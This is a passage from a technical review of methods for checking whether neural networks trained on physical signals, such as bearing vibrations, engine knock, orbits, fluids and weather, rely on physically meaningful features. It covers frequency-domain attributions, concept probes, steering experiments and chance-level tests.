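$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

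The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

A signal of four pressure values, 51, 49, 51 and 49 bar, shows the problem with attributing a prediction to time samples. The signal is a constant 50 bar plus a ripple of 1 bar. Suppose the network measures the ripple by computing $f = (x_0 - x_1 + x_2 - x_3)/4 = 1$. With a baseline of zeros, the four samples score 12.75, −12.25, 12.75 and −12.25. These scores add up to the output of 1, as they should, but their size comes almost entirely from the constant pressure, which has no effect on the output. If the constant pressure were 100 bar, the scores would roughly double, although the ripple and the output would stay the same.

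To score frequencies, the researcher describes the signal by its transform, $z = T(x)$, and applies the method to

$$\tilde f(z) = f\big(T^{-1}(z)\big).$$

This function turns the spectrum back into a signal and passes it to the network, so it gives the same outputs as before and needs no retraining. For the Fourier transform and a zero baseline, the score of frequency $k$ works out as

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \sum_n \bar g_n\, c_{k,n},$$

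where $\bar g_n$ is the gradient at sample $n$, averaged along the path, and $c_{k,n}$ is the part of sample $n$ that frequency $k$ contributes. In the example, the constant pressure scores 0 and the ripple scores 1.

Fourier entries are complex numbers, which the original method doesn't cover. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, derived a version for complex transforms that keeps the completeness property. They also analyzed a network with one convolutional filter, followed by ReLU and an average over time. They proved that if the input is a single tone of amplitude $a$, the tone's frequency scores $ab/\pi$, where $b$ is the filter's frequency response at that frequency, and all other frequencies score zero. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks such as the knock network.

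The group also applied the method to a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. In theory, the signal has strong components at the heart rate and at twice that frequency, and arm movements add others. In one recording, the estimate was off by 0.9 beats per minute, and the scores were concentrated on the two heart components. In another, it was off by 27 beats per minute, and the highest scores fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. These are only two examples, but a deletion test supports the ranking more generally. Deleting the top 3% of frequency entries changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time samples.

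*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) puts a Fourier transform in front of the network and applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards layer by layer. According to *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), this is the only method in the packages it reviewed that gives frequency scores for a network that takes time samples as input. Kechris and colleagues have also released code, so engineers have at least two options.

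When theory predicts a moment instead of a frequency, time samples are the right parts of the signal to score. *Multi-Output Convolutional Neural Network for Improved Parameter Extraction* (Breshears, Giridharagopal and Ginger, 2025) trained a network on signals from a microscope that uses a vibrating cantilever to study solar-cell materials. When a laser switches on, the cantilever's frequency shifts quickly and then slowly recovers. Earlier work suggested that the initial shift reflects the moving charges in the material, while the recovery mostly reflects the cantilever. Consistent with this, the attribution scores were high along the initial shift and almost absent during the recovery. For knock, scores over time could similarly show whether a network responds when the ringing starts.

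### Moving the scores to the envelope spectrum

For bearings, theory makes its predictions in the envelope spectrum. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker and colleagues wrote the vibration as an envelope $A(t)$ multiplied by a fast oscillation with phase $r(t)$:

$$x(t) = A(t)\cos r(t).$$

They took the Fourier transform of $A$ to get the envelope spectrum $Z$ and stored the phase $r$ separately. The network with the added transform is then

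$$\tilde f(Z) = f\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(Z)\cos r\big).$$

The phase stays fixed, so only the entries of $Z$ receive scores. If the outer-ring fault frequency is 76 Hz, for example, raising the 76 Hz entry makes the ringing swell and fade more strongly 76 times per second, without changing the frequency of the ringing. The added step is linear in $Z$ and works like one more layer at the start of the network, so standard attribution software can handle it.

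An attribution map alone doesn't contain a theoretical value to compare it with, and *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that judging its plausibility usually takes an expert's visual inspection. Decker and colleagues replaced this inspection with two numbers. Let $\phi_i$ be the score of entry $i$ and $I$ the set of entries that an engineer would check, namely those within 2% of the outer-ring fault frequency or one of its 10 harmonics. The informative attribution share is

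$$\mathrm{IAS} = \frac{\sum_{i\in I}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|},$$

and the informative signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is

$$\mathrm{ISNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in I}\phi_i^2}{\sum_{i\notin I}\phi_i^2}.$$

Suppose two fault entries score 3 and 4, and 25 other entries score 1 each. The share is 7/32, or 22%, and the ratio is 10 log₁₀(25/25) = 0 dB. The share looks low because many small scores add up. The group added the ratio because squaring gives large scores more weight. The values that random scores would produce depend on how many entries belong to $I$, so neither number means much without that chance level.

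Both measures also ignore the sign of the scores. A network that lowered its fault probability whenever the 76 Hz peak grew would count as well aligned, although an engineer would consider it wrong. The signed sum over $I$ would reveal such a network and require no extra computation.

### Three networks on the Paderborn bearings

Decker and colleagues tested the measures on vibration recordings from Paderborn University of six undamaged bearings, six with artificial damage to the outer ring and five with real damage from accelerated life tests. They trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and an LSTM (a recurrent network that processes a signal step by step and keeps a memory) to separate healthy signals from artificial faults at 1,500 revolutions per minute. All three networks detected more than 99% of the faults in the training set of 10,950 signals.

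The first test used real faults, and the second used a new speed of 900 revolutions per minute. In the table, precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct, and recall is the fraction of faults that the detector finds. The last row shows results for the simple detector described earlier, which applies a threshold to the share of the envelope spectrum's energy at the fault frequency.

| Detector | Precision, real faults | Recall, real faults | Precision, 900 rpm | Recall, 900 rpm |
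|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.994 | 0.581 |
| Recurrent | 0.991 | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.524 |
| Fully connected | 0.958 | 0.639 | 0.487 | 0.462 |
| Envelope threshold | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.657 | 0.844 |

The networks therefore differed greatly despite almost identical results in training. The fully connected network missed over a third of the faults. At 900 revolutions per minute it was nearly useless, because only 49% of its alarms were correct. Since 45% of the signals were faults, random alarms would have been correct almost as often.

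The group measured alignment on 200 training signals and 200 signals at the new speed that each network had classified as faults. They used four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to make the result less dependent on any one of them. On training faults that the simple detector could find, the convolutional network had the highest alignment, followed by the recurrent network and then the fully connected network. Recall on real faults followed the same order. An engineer with only the training data could have used alignment to choose the best of the three networks, which training accuracy would not have identified.

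Three networks can be ranked in only six orders, so the rankings would match by chance one time in six. The networks also differ in architecture, and the convolutional one might generalize better for reasons unrelated to the fault frequency. A stronger test would be to train many networks of the same type from different random starting weights and check whether alignment predicts recall among them.

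Alignment was also a poor predictor of how much performance would drop at the new speed. The convolutional network was the best aligned at 1,500 revolutions per minute, yet its recall fell from 0.956 to 0.581. A network can give the fault frequency its highest scores at one speed but fail to follow that frequency when the speed changes. At 900 revolutions per minute, alignment was low for all three networks, though higher for the convolutional and recurrent ones, whose alarms remained reliable.

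### Faults that engineers cannot see

The simple detector missed about 18% of the training faults. The networks found almost all the training faults, but their alignment was much lower on those the detector missed, with negative signal-to-noise ratios. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks use other characteristics when the classic symptoms are absent.

Part of the gap between visible and invisible faults could arise even in a network that ignores the strike rate, such as one that measures only the average power of the vibration. This power is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the envelope spectrum. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients would then give each entry a score proportional to its square, so the fault frequency's share of the attribution would equal its share of the energy. The group used this same share of energy to sort the faults into visible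 and invisible ones. However, this effect can't easily explain why the three networks differ from each other on visible faults.

Low alignment on invisible faults could be a defect or a discovery, depending on what the networks use instead. Some evidence points to a discovery. On real faults, the convolutional network's recall was 20 percentage points higher than the simple detector's, so the network caught faults that the detector missed in at least a fifth of the fault signals. These signals came from damaged bearings not in the training set, and the network raised few false alarms.

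The new cue might be the usual one in a less obvious form. Engineers often filter the vibration before computing its envelope, to keep the machine's resonance and remove noise. The simple detector skips this step, but a convolutional network could learn such a filter and then measure the strike rate in the filtered signal. Its scores on the unfiltered envelope spectrum might still look scattered, because other vibrations dominate that spectrum.

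The main reason to suspect a flaw is that the data contain only six undamaged bearings. Decker and colleagues do not say whether the healthy test signals came from different bearings than the healthy training signals. If they came from the same ones, a network could recognise those six bearings and report a fault for anything else, which would give high recall on new damage without learning anything about faults. The results at 900 revolutions per minute are evidence against the simplest version of this shortcut. Healthy bearings vibrate differently at a new speed, yet the precision and recall imply that the convolutional network raised false alarms on only about 0.3% of the healthy signals.

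Testing the networks on undamaged bearings they were not trained on would help to settle the question, as would examining which frequencies score highly when the fault frequency does not. High scores at the shaft's frequency, for instance, might reflect slight differences in how technicians mounted each bearing. An engineer could check this by remounting a bearing.

### Ringing frequency and strike rate together

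Two faults with the same strike rate can be hard to tell apart in the envelope spectrum, and two with the same resonance can be hard to tell apart in the raw spectrum. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CS-SHAP*, moved the attributions to a plane with both frequencies as axes. They first compute a short-time spectrum $S(f,t)$, the spectrum of a short window that slides along the signal, and then take a second Fourier transform over time:

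$$C(f,\alpha) = \mathcal F_{t\to\alpha}\big[\,|S(f,t)|^2\,\big].$$

At each ringing frequency $f$ (the carrier), the energy rises and falls as the balls strike the defect, and the second transform finds the rate $\alpha$ of this rise and fall. A 4 kHz resonance that a ball excites 76 times per second appears at $f$ = 4 kHz and $\alpha$ = 76 Hz. The group keeps the phase of $S$ so they can convert the plane back into a signal. They then compute approximate Shapley values for patches of the plane, replacing absent patches with values from other signals.

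The first test used simulated signals, so the components that distinguished the classes were known. Every signal contained a 1.5 kHz oscillation re-excited 50 times per second, which carried no information about the class. The first fault added ringing at 2.5 kHz, re-excited 100 times per second, and the second added ringing at 3.5 kHz, re-excited 125 times per second. Healthy signals had a second component with random frequencies. The noise was as strong as the signal, but a convolutional network classified 99.98% of the test signals correctly. The scores on the plane matched the design. The shared component scored zero, each fault component counted towards its own class and against the others, and the absence of both fault components counted towards "healthy". Scores over time samples showed no useful pattern.

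This test compares the scores with how the group built the signals, but a network could in principle take a shortcut, such as looking only at the ringing frequency. The accuracy makes that unlikely. The random component in healthy signals rings between 1 and 4 kHz, and in about 7% of them it falls within 50 Hz of one of the two fault resonances. A network that ignored the strike rate and mistook these signals for faults would have an overall accuracy of about 98%.

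In a standard bearing dataset from Case Western Reserve University, the outer-ring fault excited resonances at about 2.9 and 3.4 kHz at the same strike rate, so attributions over the envelope spectrum could not separate them. CS-SHAP gave more weight to the one at 3.4 kHz. An inner-ring fault and a ball fault both had energy near 3.3 kHz, and attributions over the raw spectrum gave that region both positive and negative scores. Chen and colleagues call these mixed scores an error that their method avoids.

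That conclusion is less certain than the simulation result, because nobody knows what the network relied on in the real recordings. The group identified the important components by inspecting the signals, and a network may actually respond to neighbouring frequencies in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluations lack an objective standard and rely on human judgement. They also mention the amount of computation required, which *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) aims to reduce with a faster approximation for several domains, including the envelope spectrum.

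### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between a network's output for an input and its output for a baseline, so the scores depend on the baseline as much as on the input. In *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection Based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026) compared three baselines on the same network. They mounted a wing section on a flexible beam in a wind tunnel and shook it with a motor. They then sawed into the beam near its support, in steps up to half its width. A convolutional network had to use 1.5 seconds of air pressure at 37 points on the wing to distinguish six cases: no cut, four cut lengths, and an extra mass on the beam. It averaged 91.6% accuracy with the wing level and 89.2% with the wing tilted 8 degrees.

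The first baseline was zero everywhere, representing still air. The second kept each sensor's fluctuations but removed its mean. With both, sensors around the leading edge, where the air first meets the wing, scored highest. For the level wing, the scores came in bursts, which suggested that the network responds to repeating patterns in time. The third baseline kept each sensor's mean but removed its fluctuations. The leading edge still stood out, but the scores were much smaller and scattered over single time steps. When the scores were summed over time, most sensors' totals fell between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with a range of about −2 to 2 for the other baselines.

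Completeness helps to explain the smaller scores. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.95 for the full signal and 0.60 for the baseline, only 0.35 remains to distribute. To check how much information each baseline retained, the group fed the baselines themselves to the network:

| Input | Accuracy, level wing | Accuracy, tilted wing |
|---|---|---|
| Full signal | 91.6% | 89.2% |
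| Means only | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Fluctuations only | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Means only, retrained network | 86.5% | 83.7% |
| Fluctuations only, retrained network | 47.4% | 34.8% |

Franz and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on differences in mean pressure between sensors and less on changes over time. The bursts in the first maps could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. Accuracy may have dropped to chance (16.7%) on fluctuations alone partly because those inputs were unlike any in training, but the results from the retrained networks confirm that the means hold more information.

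This makes physical sense, because a cut beam twists more under load, which changes the angle at which the air meets the wing. But the group has not established that this static twist explains all of the pressure shift, and has no physical explanation for the strong negative scores at one leading-edge sensor. The formula also multiplies each gradient by the distance from the baseline, so sensors can get high scores partly because their pressure is far from zero, like the samples in the four-value example.

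An engineer who studies knock faces the same choice. With a baseline of zero pressure, the scores account for the whole output, including the effect of the hump, but the path passes through scaled-down cycles that no engine produces. With an average normal cycle as the baseline, the scores show what distinguishes this cycle from ordinary combustion, possibly including an earlier or steeper pressure rise. If the baseline is the same cycle without its 3.3 to 4.1 kHz band, the scores add up to the effect of the ringing in that band. Kechris and colleagues point out that scoring in a transformed domain makes such filtered baselines easy to define, although they used only a zero baseline in their experiments.

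### Checking attributions against known frequencies

Attribution methods can give different results for the same network, so it helps to test them on signals whose distinguishing frequencies are known. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, built such signals from a sine wave of rising frequency, like the vibration of a machine speeding up. In one class they cut off the peaks of the wave, which adds higher harmonics. Both classes also contained two tones at fixed frequencies. A good explanation should highlight the harmonics, not the fixed tones.

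The networks took spectra as input and classified every test signal correctly, but none of the three methods met all the conditions. Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, highlighted the harmonics and not the fixed tones, but for normal signals it also highlighted parts of the spectrum that seemed to contain nothing relevant. LRP marked the harmonics as relevant, but also the fixed tones. The third method, a version of LIME, swapped frequency bands between the classes and fitted a simple model to the effects. It identified the right region, but only as a broad band and only for the dataset as a whole.

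The methods disagreed more on real data from a motor with an unbalanced shaft. For a network with 99.7% accuracy, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted vibrations whose frequency rises with the motor's speed, as expected for an imbalance. LRP mostly highlighted resonances at fixed frequencies. An engineer using only one method could therefore have either concluded that the network had learned the physics or doubted it, depending on the method. Mey and Neufeld judged the maps by eye and scaled the colours differently for each method, which may have exaggerated the difference.

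Simulated signals are an imperfect standard for judging attributions, because the researcher knows what distinguishes the classes but not what the network learned. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) describes an attribution method that highlighted a frequency that was supposed to be irrelevant. Tests with single sine waves and a little noise showed that the network did respond to that frequency, so the attribution was correct.

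Attribution scores can be checked against how the network responds when each frequency band is removed. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) did this for networks that detect unusual machine sounds, measuring how well each method's scores correlated with the effect of removing each band. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input one at a time, had the highest correlation. Integrated gradients had a moderate correlation, and Grad-CAM's varied from machine to machine. The comparison favours occlusion because occlusion works almost the same way as the test, so its lead doesn't show that it is also the best guide to redundant bands or filtering artefacts.

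## Testing for a physical concept with simulated signals

In recorded signals, physical quantities tend to change together. For instance, a cycle with stronger ringing usually has a steeper pressure rise, so it is hard to tell which of the two a network responds to. A researcher who calculates a signal from the theory can change the ringing frequency and keep everything else the same. The researcher can then feed such signals directly to the network, or use them as examples for a probe that looks for a physical concept in the network's activations.

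### Tuning curves

A tuning curve shows how a network's output changes with one property of an artificial input. For the knock network, a researcher could take a recorded normal cycle $x_n$ and add a decaying sine wave from time $t_0$ onwards:

$$x'_n = x_n + A\,e^{-(t_n-t_0)/\tau}\,\sin\big(2\pi f\,(t_n-t_0)\big).$$

The frequency $f$ rises from 1 to 20 kHz in small steps, while the amplitude $A$ (say 1 bar) and the decay time $\tau$ (say 1 millisecond) stay fixed. At each step, the researcher averages the network's score over many normal cycles. Using real cycles preserves the pressure hump.

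If the network relies on the lowest mode, the score should be high between 3.5 and 3.9 kHz for a 145 mm bore and between 2.7 and 3.0 kHz for a 190 mm bore. These ranges allow for cooling. The higher modes cover most of the range from 5.8 to 11.3 kHz for the smaller bore and from 4.4 to 8.6 kHz for the larger one, so they would probably produce a broad hump rather than separate peaks.

The network doesn't receive the bore as an input. If it has learned one set of frequencies for all engines, the curve will have both low peaks, whichever engine the normal cycle came from. If it has learned which frequency belongs to which engine, the peak will move when the researcher replaces a cycle from a 145 mm bore engine with one from a 190 mm bore engine.

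The network could also produce a flat, high curve and still detect well. Normal cycles contain little ringing at any frequency, so training does little to discourage a response to ringing at 5 or 15 kHz, even if no mode lies there. Such a network would rely on ringing in general rather than on a particular resonance.

The curve can also reveal that a network only measures steepness. A 1 bar sine wave climbs by about 0.27 bar per sample at 3.9 kHz and about twice as fast at 8.1 kHz, so such a network's score would rise steadily with frequency instead of peaking at the modes.

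### A strike rate as a concept

A single burst of ringing has no strike rate, so testing a bearing network takes a whole train of bursts. Decker and colleagues simulated such trains for their study of vibration concepts:

$$i(t) = \sum_k a\,\delta(t - k/f_{\text{char}} + t_0), \qquad h(t) = e^{-t/\tau}\cos(2\pi f_{\text{res}}t), \qquad x(t) = (h * i)(t) + \varepsilon(t).$$

The impulse train $i$ has one spike of size $a$ per strike, $h$ is the ringing that a strike sets off, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The convolution places a copy of $h$ at every spike.

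For the positive examples, the group set $f_{\text{char}}$ to the fault frequency at a given shaft speed and varied everything else, including the ringing frequency, the decay and the noise. For the negative examples, they also drew the strike rate at random from an interval, so the two sets differ only in whether the strikes come at the fault frequency. If the negatives had been plain noise, a probe could have separated the sets just by detecting ringing. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats the direction a probe finds as a random quantity whose distribution depends on both sets of examples.

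The group then fed the simulated signals to a trained network and recorded the activations $h_{L-1}$ in the layer before the output. They trained a linear classifier to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. The direction $v$ perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the positive examples, is the concept activation vector. To test whether the output depends on the concept, they took real fault signals and calculated how the score $F_c$ for fault class $c$ changes with a small step along $v$:

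$$S_c(x) = \nabla_{h_{L-1}} F_c(x)\cdot v, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_c = \frac{\text{number of signals with } S_c(x) > 0}{\text{number of signals}}.$$

For example, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a signal with gradient (0.5, −0.2) has a sensitivity of 0.14, and one with gradient (0.2, −0.5) has a sensitivity of −0.28. The concept score over these two signals is 50%. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so a network that barely reacts to the strike rate can still score 100%.

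The choice of layer can also make a score look more finely graded than it is. If the last layer is linear and $F_c$ is its raw output, the gradient is the same for every signal, so each run gives either 0% or 100%. Decker and colleagues averaged ten runs with fresh simulated examples, so a reported 80% could mean that the gradient along the concept direction was positive in eight of them. If $F_c$ is a probability instead, the gradient varies between signals.

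### What the bearing networks encoded

The group trained five types of network (LeNet, AlexNet, ResNet, DenseNet and a vision transformer) on the Case Western Reserve and Paderborn recordings to distinguish healthy bearings, inner-ring faults and outer-ring faults. For each combination of shaft speed and fault type, they measured the concept score on 100 real signals, using 200 positive and 200 negative simulated examples per run.

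The linear classifier could clearly separate the right strike rate from random ones only in DenseNet and ResNet. But all five networks were highly accurate on the Case Western data, and DenseNet and ResNet tended to do worse than the others on the Paderborn data. So a network can classify well without encoding the concept in a form that a linear classifier can detect. The other three networks might still use the strike rate, because a linear classifier on one layer can miss a quantity that the network stores in a more complicated way or uses only in earlier layers.

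In DenseNet and ResNet, where the concept was readable, the scores varied widely. On the Case Western data, DenseNet always scored higher than ResNet, although the two were almost equally accurate. Decker and colleagues therefore suggest preferring DenseNet. This is sensible if relying on the strike rate helps on new machines, but they did not test either network on new machines.

On the artificial Paderborn faults, most scores for both networks were around 50% or well below it. Most predictions therefore showed no positive sensitivity to the concept, although the networks encoded it. The group concludes that the networks used other patterns. A score well below 50% could also mean that a network depends on the concept in the wrong direction, so that its fault score falls when strikes come at the right rate. Averaging the sensitivities themselves would help distinguish the two cases.

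On real Paderborn damage, DenseNet scored around 80% for outer-ring faults at both shaft speeds and much lower for inner-ring faults. It correctly identified 1,013 of 1,136 outer-ring signals (89%) but only 772 of 1,289 inner-ring signals (60%). This fits the idea that the network relies on the strike rate for outer-ring faults and uses a weaker method for inner-ring ones. But with only two fault types, the scores and detection rates could fall in the same order by chance, and inner-ring faults may be harder to detect anyway.

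So a successful linear readout is not sufficient to show reliance, and a failed one doesn't rule it out.

### Overwriting a quantity that a probe can read

The concept score relies on gradients, which describe only very small changes. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, made larger changes to networks that predict how physical systems move. Their simplest example is a network that predicts the next state of a pendulum from its current state. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1.00. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for.)

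They then overwrote the energy in one state $s$ with the energy from another state $s'$. If $u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h(s) + u\,\big(u\cdot h(s') - u\cdot h(s)\big).$$

If the network used this direction to make its prediction, the change in output should correlate with the difference in energy. The correlation was −0.01, and overwriting this direction changed the output less than overwriting a random one did. This makes physical sense because the current angle and speed determine the next state, so predicting it doesn't require calculating energy separately.

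When Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends only on energy, the correlation rose to 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. The pendulum result supports a narrower claim, because the original network stayed fixed and only the new output was trained on a task that depends on energy alone.

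They found the same pattern in a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters, where the probe's $R^2$ was 0.92 and the correlation 0.06. Their wave example is less convincing. The summary table gives an $R^2$ of 0.99 for energy, but according to the text, the network trained to predict the next state reached only 0.13, so it hardly encoded energy.

Overwriting one direction can also miss a network's reliance on a quantity, because the network may store other copies that remain intact. Liao and Cao therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) had to adjust about 20 perpendicular directions in a video-analysis network's activations to change the direction of motion it encoded. A separate probe then read the new direction of motion with an average error of about 12 degrees, compared with more than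 50 degrees when they adjusted only one to five directions.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's force law

Simulated data can also test what a trained network learns next, as in the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues. They chose this approach because a probe may find several quantities in the activations without showing which ones the network uses. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens (the units the network reads). Its predicted positions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

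In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how a system moves. The group generated 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of these quantities, and trained a copy of the network further on each. A network that organises orbits by their Newtonian state should give related outputs for similar states. This one often gave them different outputs, and it often gave similar outputs for states that were very different.

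The network predicted forces poorly after the group retrained it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system. To find the law behind its predictions, the group also retrained it on force magnitudes in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions in each of five samples. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. One of the five formulas was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance.

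As a control, the group trained another model directly on the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in every sample, so the search was not at fault.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the orbit network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins are neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's learned representations of the bins with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, too imprecise to calculate distances.

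Liu and colleagues then trained smaller networks on continuous coordinates. A probe recovered the gravitational force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 from a network that received only the two latest positions, and 0.9 from one that received 100. For the parameters of the elliptical orbit, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 with two positions and 0.998 with 100. The network that received 100 positions also predicted future positions more accurately. It may therefore have continued an ellipse, as Kepler would have, instead of calculating a force.

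This is a plausible explanation of how a network can predict orbits without Newton's law, but the evidence comes only from probes. Both networks encoded both kinds of quantity substantially, and Liu and colleagues did not overwrite either kind to see whether the predictions changed.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that retraining a network can corrupt the physics it had learned, and recommends linear probes on the unchanged network. Probes would avoid that damage, but they can't show whether the network uses the information they find. The fairest reading of the orbit result is that Newton's law was not readily available to the network for new tasks.

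### Steering physical features

Steering means pushing a network's activations along a concept direction and checking whether the output changes as expected for that concept. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) tried this on Walrus, a large network that simulates fluids and other physical systems. They averaged the activations separately for flows with vortices and for smooth flows, and used the difference between the averages, $\Delta$, as the vortex direction. During a new simulation, they replaced the activations $a$ with roughly $a + \alpha\Delta$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and then rescaled the result to the original length of $a$.

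Adding $\Delta$ to the network's activations created vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed existing ones. Directions for diffusion and for the speed of the simulation worked similarly. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid vortices, adding the vortex direction turned moving spots into spirals. The direction may therefore represent something more general, such as rotation or a spiral shape.

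The group judged the effects mainly from images of the flow and was unsure whether the results were physical. In one test, pushing against the vortex direction inverted the pressure pattern, although weaker vortices should have flattened it. Averaging the direction over space avoided the inversion but gave smaller, less well-formed vortices.

Simple controls make such evidence much stronger. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate video by gradually removing noise. They trained a probe on simulated videos to detect which way a ball rolls. They then picked 52 random starting points from which the models normally showed the ball rolling left, and pushed the activations along the probe's direction for "right".

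| Model | Rolls right after push to the right | Rolls right after text instruction | Rolls right after push to the left | Still rolls left after push to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

The last column shows that the push disrupts many videos, since a push to the left should not have changed the motion. But the ball didn't roll right in any of the disrupted videos, so disruption alone can't easily explain the reversals.

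Kneifl and colleagues could also read gravity from the activations, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9 in two of the models, but they could not steer it. Their gravity probes used activations averaged over many positions in the video. When they tried steering the rolling ball with averaged directions, the video became incoherent before the motion changed. These models therefore encode gravity, but it remains unclear whether their output depends on it.

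The layer where a quantity is easiest to read may be the wrong place to change it. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) disturbed each layer of a small version of Wan in turn. The early layers affected the video's physical plausibility most, but plausibility was easiest to read in intermediate layers.

Some steering studies don't test whether steering changes the network's output. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports control over a network's internal representation of physical plausibility, but leaves the conversion into video to future work. Such experiments show that researchers can change a probe's reading, but not yet that the network relies on what the probe measures.

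Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, measured the effect on actual forecasts. They used a sparse autoencoder to study GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature tended to be active where convection (rising air) was strong, and another where air rotated near the ground. Both processes help tropical cyclones intensify.

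The researchers reduced each feature to its normal storm-free level and reran the forecasts for seven cyclones. The predicted drop in central pressure shrank by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) when they reduced the convection feature and 3.0 hPa when they reduced the rotation feature. When they changed unrelated features that were active just as often, the median effect was less than 0.1 hPa. This is good evidence that the forecasts depend on the two features, but the labels "convection" and "rotation" are based only on statistical association.

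GraphCast usually underestimates how strongly such storms intensify, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features. With the best setting for each storm, amplifying convection halved the median pressure error. When they chose each storm's setting using the other six storms, the error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4 hPa. Amplifying rotation, with the setting chosen the same way, reduced the error to 2.5 hPa, about as well as a standard statistical correction.

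GraphCast also depends on features without any obvious physical meaning. One was active at the same points of the model's grid whatever the weather, and removing it raised a global forecast error by 19%. A test limited to physical concepts would have missed this feature. Similarly, a bearing network with a high concept score for the strike rate may also depend on something unphysical.

### Simulated signals are cleaner than real ones

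In the bearing simulation, the strikes are perfectly regular and equally strong within each signal, with a single ringing frequency and random noise. In a real bearing, the balls slip a little and other machine parts add vibrations. A probe that works on the simulated signals may therefore have found a direction that means little for real ones.

The simplification probably affects inner-ring faults most. The inner ring turns with the shaft and carries the crack through the most heavily loaded part of the bearing once per turn, so the strikes grow stronger and weaker at the shaft's frequency. Decker and colleagues mention that the strength of the strikes depends on the load, but their simulation keeps it constant. This mismatch could explain part of DenseNet's low score for inner-ring faults, but DenseNet also detects those faults poorly, which suggests a real weakness too.

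Kneifl and colleagues tested how well a probe works when the scene changes, such as when the floor is different or a can replaces the ball. The unchanged probes had a median $R^2$ of only 0.16, but their readings still had a median correlation of about 0.9 with the true values. Most of the error was a wrong scale and offset. In two of the three models, the group could largely correct this with ten videos from the new scene. All of these scenes were simulated, so transfer to real video could be harder.

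*PiCo* (2026) applies directions derived from simulated forest scenes to real satellite images. It standardises the readings to put different concepts on a common scale, but this can't correct a direction that responds to something other than the intended concept in real images.

A researcher can narrow the gap by adding simulated strikes to recordings of healthy bearings, so that only the strikes are artificial. This is similar to adding ringing to normal engine cycles to measure a tuning curve. It also helps to check whether the linear classifier trained on simulated signals can tell outer-ring faults from inner-ring faults in real recordings. If it can't, the direction probably doesn't capture the strike rate in real vibration, and a low concept score is no evidence that the network doesn't use that rate.

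## Whether the match is better than chance

Each of these checks compares something read from the network with something theory predicts, and many of the comparisons would succeed even if the network had learned nothing. A match therefore needs to be tested against the null hypothesis that the network's frequencies have nothing to do with the theory. It is evidence of learning only if it would be unusual under that hypothesis.

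### How often a random peak matches a mode

The simplest null hypothesis for the knock network is that a filter's highest peak is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 12 kHz. Five modes for each of two bores give ten predicted frequencies. With a tolerance of 5%, each prediction covers the band from 0.95 to 1.05 times its frequency, and some of the bands overlap.

| Calculated modes (kHz) | Band covered (kHz) | Width (kHz) |
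|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.83–3.13 | 0.30 |
| 3.9 | 3.71–4.10 | 0.39 |
| 4.9 | 4.69–5.19 | 0.49 |
| 6.2, 6.5 and 6.8 | 5.89–7.14 | 1.25 |
| 8.1, 8.6 and 8.9 | 7.72–9.35 | 1.64 |
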